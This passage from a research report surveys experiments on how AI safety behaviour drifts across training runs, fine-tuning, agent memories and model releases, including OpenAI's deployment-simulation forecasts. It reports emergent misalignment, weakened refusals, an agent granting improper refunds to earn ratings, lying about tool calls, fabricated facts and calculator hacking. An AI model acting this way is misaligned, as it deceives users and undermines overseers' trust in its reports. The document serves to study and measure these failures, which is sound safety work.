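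van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured both across fifty complete training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had a different random seed, which changed the starting weights as well as the data order, so these models had less in common than two forks of one snapshot.

With two exceptions, runs of the same size had similar average accuracy. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa,

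κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which was about 0.5 by the end of training on two sets of science questions. If a question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25% and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models from the same recipe can thus be interchangeable on a leaderboard and still give a particular user different answers.

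The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models. Their training error jumped suddenly and their accuracy dropped. If 4% of runs fail this way, as 2 in 50 did here, a developer who tries five learning forks has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. Statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, began to look abnormal well before the scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from such statistics, which is too late to give much warning.

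Later work covers larger models and training that developers apply after initial training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs of a coding agent that started from the same checkpoint with 8 billion weights. These are true forks, though the runs also differed in the step at which the researchers saved the final model and, in one case, in the learning rate. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) and *Beyond pass@k* (2026) repeat reinforcement learning for programming with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tunes a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed.

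| Source | Model and training | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 8B agent, reinforcement learning | 3 | Mean scores of 20.2–21.8% on tasks like those in training and 26.5–28.5% on others |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 3 | 61.7% solved at the first attempt, standard deviation 0.5 points |
| *Beyond pass@k* | 4B model, reward for each correct program | 5 | 72.3% solved at the first attempt, standard deviation 1.6 points |
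| *Beyond pass@k* | Same model, reward for success within several attempts | 5 | 71.6% solved at the first attempt, standard deviation 3.2 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35B model, LoRA fine-tuning | 3 | Accuracy varied by 7.7 points between the highest and lowest run |

The live system is one of many runs that could have happened, so its difference from a single learning fork has a standard deviation √2 times that of the runs. The typical gap is therefore about 0.7 points when the runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and about 4.5 when they have one of 3.2. The two rows for the 4B model suggest that changing only the reward can double the spread, although five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Developers therefore have to measure the spread for their own update rule, since a figure from another model could be several times too small. In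 the Greek experiment, the spread between seeds was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or the recipe.

Part of the spread in these figures comes from testing. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, scores on individual benchmarks with only 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points between runs, which the paper attributes mainly to sampling error. That is plausible, because the score of a model with a true success rate of 27% would have a standard error of more than 4 points on 100 tasks.

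*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measures how much of the apparent difference between separately trained models can come from resampling alone. The researchers sorted mathematics and other training problems by difficulty based on a model's attempts to solve them, then compared the resulting sets using the Jaccard index (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either). Sets from separately trained models had an index of 0.751. When the researchers tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, the index was only 0.798. Resampling alone therefore produced a disagreement of 0.202, about 81% of the 0.249 that looked like an effect of training.

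### Refusals and other specific behaviours

An average can stay stable while one kind of behaviour changes a lot. All three runs in the Greek experiment reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who compared only language and length would have concluded that the runs were nearly identical.

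The programming experiments show a milder version of this. The 32B runs whose success rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 points solved almost the same number of problems but varied more in how they failed. The share of programs that failed by exceeding resource limits was 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines how fine-tuning affects the harmfulness of a model's replies. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary data five times each, changing only the seed. Every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than its original, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after the same four passes through the Dolly dataset. A developer who tested only one learning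 fork would have detected the loss of safety but could have misjudged its extent by 0.09. Some of this gap may come from the random choice of words in the replies, because the spread was largest when the researchers left that randomness on.

Two models can also pass the same safety test and then respond differently to the same further training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Lu and colleagues trained branches of one initial training run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, but refused differently after further identical post-training. Some difference between them had survived fine-tuning without showing up in the refusal rate. A learning fork that matches the live system's refusals on Monday may therefore not match them after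 another week of updates, even if both learn from the same data.

### Differences that come from arithmetic

Forks can diverge even when a developer gives them the same seed, data and settings, because computers round numbers, and a rounded sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they add up thousands of products at a time, in an order that can vary.

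*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the same calculation on one processor normally gives the same result each time. A different generation of processor may perform the operations in a different order, and its matrix units may round differently in ways the manufacturer doesn't document. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the most common source of numerical noise in a live service is the changing batch size. In its tests of OpenAI's service, which used thousands of requests with fixed seeds, differences were rare and concentrated at a few positions in the text.

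Rare differences can still affect a test result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of one 7B model varied by up to nine points with batch size and the number and generation of processors. An evaluator who runs a frozen fork on older hardware than the live system could therefore measure a difference of several points even if the live system had learned nothing.

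Refusals also vary between runs of an unchanged model, so one changed reply is no evidence of learning. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tests unchanged models on harmful requests with five seeds. Even when the models always picked the most probable token, between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on the model, received a refusal with some seeds and compliance with others. With random sampling, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of these flips came from the model that judged the replies, including at least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for one tested model without random sampling.

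During training, each rounding difference alters an update, and later updates build on that change. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that two runs of one configuration can produce meaningfully different models for this reason alone. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it often uses one program to generate replies and another to calculate the updates. If the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, the model is no longer learning exactly what its developer specified.

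Developers can remove this source of divergence by fixing the order of additions, which reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20% in one implementation. DeepSeek has built a training system for its V4 model that is deterministic from end to end. With such a system, a learning fork that replays the live system's exact batches should arrive at exactly the same weights, as the unaltered copies did for Kwok and colleagues. If it doesn't, the snapshot or the log is missing something. This would be a much stricter test of the copy than comparing refusal counts, but it works only for recorded traffic.

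### How many learning forks a forecast needs

For a forecast, the developer needs several learning forks and has to separate real differences between them from sampling error. The furniture shop had three, which granted 17, 22 and 34 of 400 improper refunds after a simulated week. That is 4.3%, 5.5% and 8.5%, with a mean of 6.1% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Sampling error on 400 requests accounts for about 1.2 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the forks' true rates is about

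√(2.2² − 1.2²) ≈ 1.8 points.

This spread includes differences in the simulated traffic as well as in the learning, and three forks are too few to estimate it well. If the true rates follow a bell curve, a 95% forecast for the live system extends nearly 10 points either side of 6.1%, so it can't rule out a rate of 0% or 15%. With ten forks and the same spread, the margin would be between 4 and 5 points. Testing each of the three forks on more requests would reduce the sampling error, but the developer would still have seen only three possible histories.

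Even ten forks would understate the spread if real users respond to what the system has learned. Laboratory copies learn from a fixed set of images, texts or programming problems, and their mistakes don't change what they receive next. In the earlier example of an assistant whose compliance attracts more harmful requests, each extra point of compliance adds half a point the following week. Suppose two forks of that assistant settled one point apart on fixed traffic. Two live copies that differed as much in what they had learned would settle two points apart, because the first point adds a half, the half adds a quarter, and so on.

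## Experiments that measure one learner repeatedly

Training copies separately shows how widely the possible outcomes vary. A developer using a week-old test result also needs to know how much a single system changes in that time. Researchers measure this kind of change by testing the same learner at successive points. Most of them test frozen forks, but the learners they study have no real users.

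The simplest forecast from such a series is that the next score will equal the last one. Anyone who relies on an old result is making this forecast, so its average error measures the risk of doing so.

### How far fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples was enough to break down its refusals. Refusals also weakened after fine-tuning on harmless data, which matters more for a system that learns from ordinary users.

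Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured both effects on LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They trained it on 10,000 prompts to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that look similar. Then they fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or programming. In a second version of each experiment, a tenth of the examples were harmful questions with harmful answers.

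They measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 66.0% for mathematics, 46.4% for programming and 6.2% for classifying film reviews. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rates were 76.7%, 86.9% and 78.3%. A developer who forecast the film-review model's rate from a week of harmless traffic would have been wrong by more than 70 points in a week when attackers supplied a tenth of the data.

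Alssum and colleagues report results only for the end of training, which took about 3,000 updates for mathematics. Their results show how large the change was but not when it happened.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every ten steps, they gave each model a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell gradually, although nobody had put harmful material into the training. However, they smoothed the trend across neighbouring points, so a sudden drop would also look gradual on their chart. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe replies only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

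### Misalignment that appears late in training

An update can also change behaviour that has little to do with what the system was learning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security holes, sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world in reply to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The measured rate depended heavily on the questions, with about 20% of replies misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

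In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved a checkpoint roughly every five steps. Each checkpoint then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each. One sentence is about being betrayed by someone the speaker trusted. The DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

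Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a version trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and three others did so in one:

| Model | Last safe step, first run | Last safe step, second run |
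|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No misalignment | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No misalignment | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No misalignment | 36 |

In the first run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the two versions stayed near zero for eight steps, then widened sharply to 3.1 points by the end. Snapshots at steps 8 and 40 would have come before and after the whole change. The first would have given no warning, and the second would have revealed the change only if the developer asked about something other than code. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of its new task, so a developer who tested only its coding would have thought it had almost finished changing.

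The table may also overstate how long the models stayed safe. Schreiber and Goldstein accepted any checkpoint that showed no statistically significant difference from the secure version, so they could have missed a small real difference. Misalignment also began twice as early in one run of Qwen3-235B as in the other, so a single learning fork would have been a poor guide to when the live system would change.

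The kind of data also affected the timing. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task. Medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm and safety, which may be why the models became misaligned sooner.

A developer who tests at the right moment can still choose the wrong test. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the code-trained models TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Fifteen runs got significantly worse at truthfulness or alignment, but only five got worse at both. A developer using only the alignment test would have missed eight of these runs, and one using only the truthfulness test would have missed two. A single measure of how much a model has changed wouldn't help either. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that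 alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour during such training, and that it degraded last, after style and persona had changed.

Two snapshots could miss a change that reversed between them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. As few as 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice barely brought it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. Misalignment that appears and disappears between two tests therefore seems less likely than the first result suggested, though the researchers studied only one model.

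Turner and colleagues had reported that the path of the weights turned sharply as misalignment set in, which might serve as an early warning. Rao and colleagues also looked for such a turn, by comparing the weights five steps before and five steps after each point. Their measure is −1 if the weights travel in a straight line and +1 if they double back. It jumped near step 200 in the first phase but not in the later phases, and across their experiments such jumps did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. A developer who ran the behavioural tests only after a jump could therefore miss a change.

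### Agents that become less safe as they gain experience

A system that learns through notes can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any training. Shao and colleagues gave SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of ordinary programming problems and had it distil strategies from them. Before the first round, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers tested it only before and after the three rounds, so it is unknown whether each round contributed equally.

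They followed a second agent more closely. It handled customer service for simulated customers over 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs show that this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The invented furniture shop's agent went wrong in much the same way, because of one entry in its notes.

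A forecast of no change would have been accurate for this agent until round 50 and badly wrong at round 60. The agent may already have been getting slightly worse before the collapse, because ten questions are too few to reliably detect a small decline. An agent that behaves unsafely 10% of the time would still answer all ten safely about a third of the time.

Shao and colleagues contrast this sudden failure with the gradual decline they saw when weights changed. The contrast doesn't always hold. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned abruptly through changes to its weights, and safety has declined in a different pattern in other agents with memories. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models whose weights stayed fixed while their memories filled with experience from harmless tasks. In one experiment, the agents controlled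 a simulated household and took a safety test every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, and no agent returned to its original rate. In longer runs of up to 800 steps, safety declined further, so two matching snapshots don't prove that a system has stopped changing.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, before and after giving them a fixed memory. Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, which covers harmful tasks in a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A forecast of no change would have been too low by 12 points on average. The seven rises were similar, however, so predicting each model's rise from the average of the other six reduces the error to about 2 points.

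A developer who has watched several systems learn could correct a new snapshot's result in the same way, provided the test doesn't change. The average rise was 8 points on the household tasks but only 3 on Agent-SafetyBench, another set of web tasks, so a correction for one test would be badly wrong for another.

The cause seems to be that the stored experience describes how to get things done but contains little about when to stop, and the agent applies it to requests it would otherwise refuse. To check that longer prompts alone weren't responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, the attack success rate for GPT-4o was 51% with experience gathered during use and 38% with the extra instructions, close to the original 37%.

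Agents can also become less safe by reorganising their work. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that scores best on coding problems. After 20 rounds of changes, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final sequence, the agent wrote three answers and selected one, but the selection favoured detailed answers, which were often the more dangerous ones when the request was harmful. A developer who read this sequence without testing it could easily have approved it.

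In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote their own tool for a harmless job and then got a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to write files outside its folder. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. A tool that passes every test on earlier jobs can therefore cause harm on a later one without any further learning, because the input is different.

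### How well one round predicts the next

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports enough repeated scores to check some forecasts. The benchmark gives an agent a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. The agent then completes three rounds of related tasks, and its response is added to the memory after each round. In half of the experiments, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. The benchmark has 108 question tasks on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 workflow tasks that involve tools.

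Averaging the published attack success rates of the nine models gives:

| Tasks | User feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions | Biased | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Workflows | None | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Workflows | Biased | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

Without feedback, performance clearly worsened from round to round on the workflows but not on the questions, although Xie and colleagues write that there was no clear worsening. The averages they report for the two kinds of task combined are 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%, but the individual scores they publish average 75.9%, 79.6% and 79.8%.

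The rise in the third row may still have nothing to do with learning, because each round uses different tasks and later ones may be harder to handle safely. Two Qwen models also did the workflow tasks without memory, and attack success rose from 78.3% to 89.2% for one and from 77.1% to 88.0% for the other. Comparing the two conditions within the same round better isolates the effect of the biased feedback. For the questions, feedback made no difference in round 1, but added 6.7 points in round 2 and 10.3 in round 3. For the workflows, it added 3.9 points and then 5.8.

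Forecasts improved after the first update. On the questions with biased feedback, a forecast of no change was off by an average of 8.0 points for round 2 and 3.4 for round 3. With this many questions, chance alone could produce an error of about 4 points. On the workflows, the errors were 11.1 and 4.5 points.

Extending the trend predicted round 3 scores less accurately than assuming no change. For the questions, adding each model's first rise to its round 2 score gives an average error of about 7 points, because most of the change had already happened. A developer who drew a line through two snapshots would have doubled the error here compared with assuming no change.

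GPT-5 looked safest at first but was the hardest to forecast. In round 1 of the questions, its attack success rate was 49%, compared with 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After two rounds of biased feedback, the rates were 78% for GPT-5, 80% for Gemini and 77% for Claude. Someone who chose GPT-5 for its initial 17-point lead would have lost that advantage within those two rounds.

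These figures come from a harsh test that supplied misleading memories from the start and simulated a user who consistently rewards the wrong thing, so they shouldn't be treated as estimates for an ordinary product. Three rounds are also too few to show whether attack success would keep rising or level off.

### Settings in which behaviour stays stable

Updating doesn't have to weaken refusals. Alssum and colleagues tried several methods that researchers had developed to stop neural networks from forgetting earlier tasks. The most reliable was Dark Experience Replay. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some safety prompts together with the scores that the safe model gives to every possible next token. Training then minimises

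L = error on the user's examples + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where x is a stored prompt, z is the safe model's set of scores for it, f(x) is the current model's set, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The model can learn freely from its users as long as it keeps responding to the stored prompts as it did before.

A cheaper method, Learning without Forgetting, stores no safety prompts. It penalises changes in how the model represents the user's own examples internally. The two methods gave very different results as the share of harmful data in the mathematics task increased:

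| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

For Learning without Forgetting, the main results in Alssum and colleagues' paper show identical attack success rates with clean data and with 10% harmful data on all three tasks. Tests at only those two levels would have suggested that harmful data made no difference, but the method collapsed at the next level tested. One of the two identical sets of results may be a copying mistake, so it is uncertain where the collapse begins.

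Limiting changes to the weights was less dependable. With Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights most important for the safety task, attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time after training on harmless mathematics. A developer therefore can't rely on a small weight penalty instead of testing refusals.

Dark Experience Replay preserved refusals partly by making the model too cautious. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A behavioural profile that included only attack success would have shown almost no drift, even though the model had become noticeably less useful. The experiment included only one round of fine-tuning after safety training, so it does not show whether the method would keep working over months of updates.

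Emergent misalignment can also be avoided. Schreiber and Goldstein tested open models on insecure code in two runs, and six of the models never showed it. For GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default shrank the gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 to 0.56 points while keeping 97.7% of the new skill. In most of the affected open models, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. But stopping early requires testing intermediate checkpoints, and if a live system keeps learning, its training has no natural end.

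The safety of an agent with a memory depends heavily on what the memory contains. When Zhao and colleagues mixed examples of refusing harmful tasks into an agent's experience, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. *EchoSafe* uses a memory of past reflections to improve a model's safety decisions about images and text. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites it as evidence that memory can support safety, but not as a guarantee that it will do so in agents with text memories.

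Instructing agents helped less than improving their notes. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading entries, along with web search for the question tasks. On those tasks, without biased feedback, this kept the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro between 13% and 19% in all three rounds. The rate for GPT-5 started at a similar 16% but, with biased feedback, rose to 44% in round 2 and 46% in round 3.

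Whether a method prevents forgetting can also depend on which parts of the model are trained. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) compared five methods for preventing forgetting in image classifiers, including Learning without Forgetting and a version of Elastic Weight Consolidation. They varied how many layers could change, from the last block to the whole network, and repeated the comparison on five image datasets with 11 task orders each. The ranking of the methods often changed with the number of trainable layers. When more layers were trained, the updates were also larger and the models forgot more.

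Alssum and colleagues trained only the weights that LoRA adds, so their ranking may not carry over to a live system that updates all its weights. A developer who changes how many weights are trained would need to test the model's stability again, even with the same protective method and the same traffic.

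## A test of replay on production conversations

The learners in those experiments had no real users, but OpenAI has tested replay on real ChatGPT conversations and checked its forecasts against what the models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with one model, have its successor write new replies, and count how often those replies break a rule or mislead the user. The models did not update their weights from use between releases, so the study leaves out the added difficulty of a system that keeps learning.

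### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. The part that remains is called a prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
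4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading instruction for each kind, and count how often each one occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for replies by model X to conversations taken from the deployment of model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers people who were talking to GPT-5.2. If r(X → Y) is the share of those replies that show some behaviour, and r(X) is the share in X's own live use, the forecast is simply

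r(X) ≈ r(X → Y).

A prefix can contain many turns, but the new model writes only one reply. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. Roughly 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, going back to August 2025. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer. Software first removed identifying details. The sample includes only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The results may not hold for those uses, since someone with a harmful request might well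 prefer a Temporary Chat, for instance.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine involve misaligned conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply of each conversation. A grader that is too strict should raise both the simulated and real rates, so its errors partly cancel out when the two are compared. Each rate still depends on the grader's judgement, however.

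### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other covers nine kinds of disallowed content and uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Because models fail these prompts far more often than ordinary ones, the researchers used a formula to convert the scores into predicted rates in production. The formula has two constants for each category, fitted to only three earlier models.

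The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The two methods differed on only five of the 13, and three of those concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts couldn't predict a rise or a fall there. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

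OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times for forecasts of the rates themselves, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and almost any sensible forecast would reproduce that pattern. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change since GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 times for both. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how different the two methods could be on individual behaviours:

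| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

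The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It predicted less than half the real rate of fabricated facts, while the previous model's rate was fairly close. The simulation underestimated the rates of 12 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates if a developer uses the forecast to decide whether to release a model.

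For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. If the forecast is p, and K of N real replies show the behaviour, the score is

−[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. They averaged the difference between two methods' scores over the categories. If neither method were better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the p-value is the share of all possible combinations of signs that favour the simulation at least as much as the real one. Nine categories have 512 combinations. Against Challenging Prompts, the simulation had the better score in 6 of 9 categories, and 24 of the 512 combinations were at least as favourable, which gives p = 0.0469.

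The simulation did better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average (p = 0.6567). Its gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining shortfall came from calculator hacking.

Even the favourable result is weaker evidence because the researchers revised their analysis along the way. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. Later they found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2. Correcting these errors made the simulation look worse by comparison.

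| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| Improved pipeline, outcomes not yet seen | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected inputs | 0.657 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues write that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not be called confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

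They also point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a real advantage, because large changes matter most to a developer. But the researchers could identify the behaviours with large changes only after the release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on those.

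### What caused the largest errors

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

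To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again after its release. They measured the gap between two rates a and b as S(a, b), the larger divided by the smaller, and made three comparisons:

environment error = S( r(5.4 → 5.4), r(5.4) )

prefix error = S( r(5.4 → 5.2), r(5.4 → 5.4) )

full error = S( r(5.4 → 5.2), r(5.4) ).

The environment error compares the same model's simulated and live replies to the same kind of traffic. Apart from chance, any gap must come from how the pipeline generates replies. The prefix error keeps the model and pipeline fixed and changes the conversations, so it measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's traffic instead of GPT-5.4's. The two errors can cancel each other out, as the parts of transfer error can.

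In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected the difference. OpenAI had the exact model and its forecast was still off by this much, so a fork with the right weights may still behave differently from the live system.

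The pipeline seems to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median environment error of a factor of 1.2 for GPT-5.5, which is mostly consistent with chance. That figure covers disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether calculator hacking would now be easier to forecast. The changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the new pipeline's rates weren't comparable with the old ones. A developer who tests snapshots at intervals would have the same problem after every improvement to the sandbox, and would need to rerun the earlier snapshots to keep the series consistent.

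Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period of each model's use, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. The weekly rate of a typical behaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes occurred between models. Changes in what users asked could explain some of the weekly variation, as could OpenAI's edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. If rates can vary this much in a model that isn't learning, a rise from one week to the next in a learning model is weak evidence that learning caused it.

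### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder for agents, because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Rebuilding all of these as they were at the time is often impractical, and using the real ones would be unsafe.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.4 as the original agent and GPT-5.5 as its replacement. The imitator had four aids:

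- It could read the original session, so that it could return the recorded result when the new agent made the same call, including failures such as a dropped connection.
- It had the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands that needed nothing from outside.
- It could search a database of past tool calls and responses.
- It had read-only access to network services.

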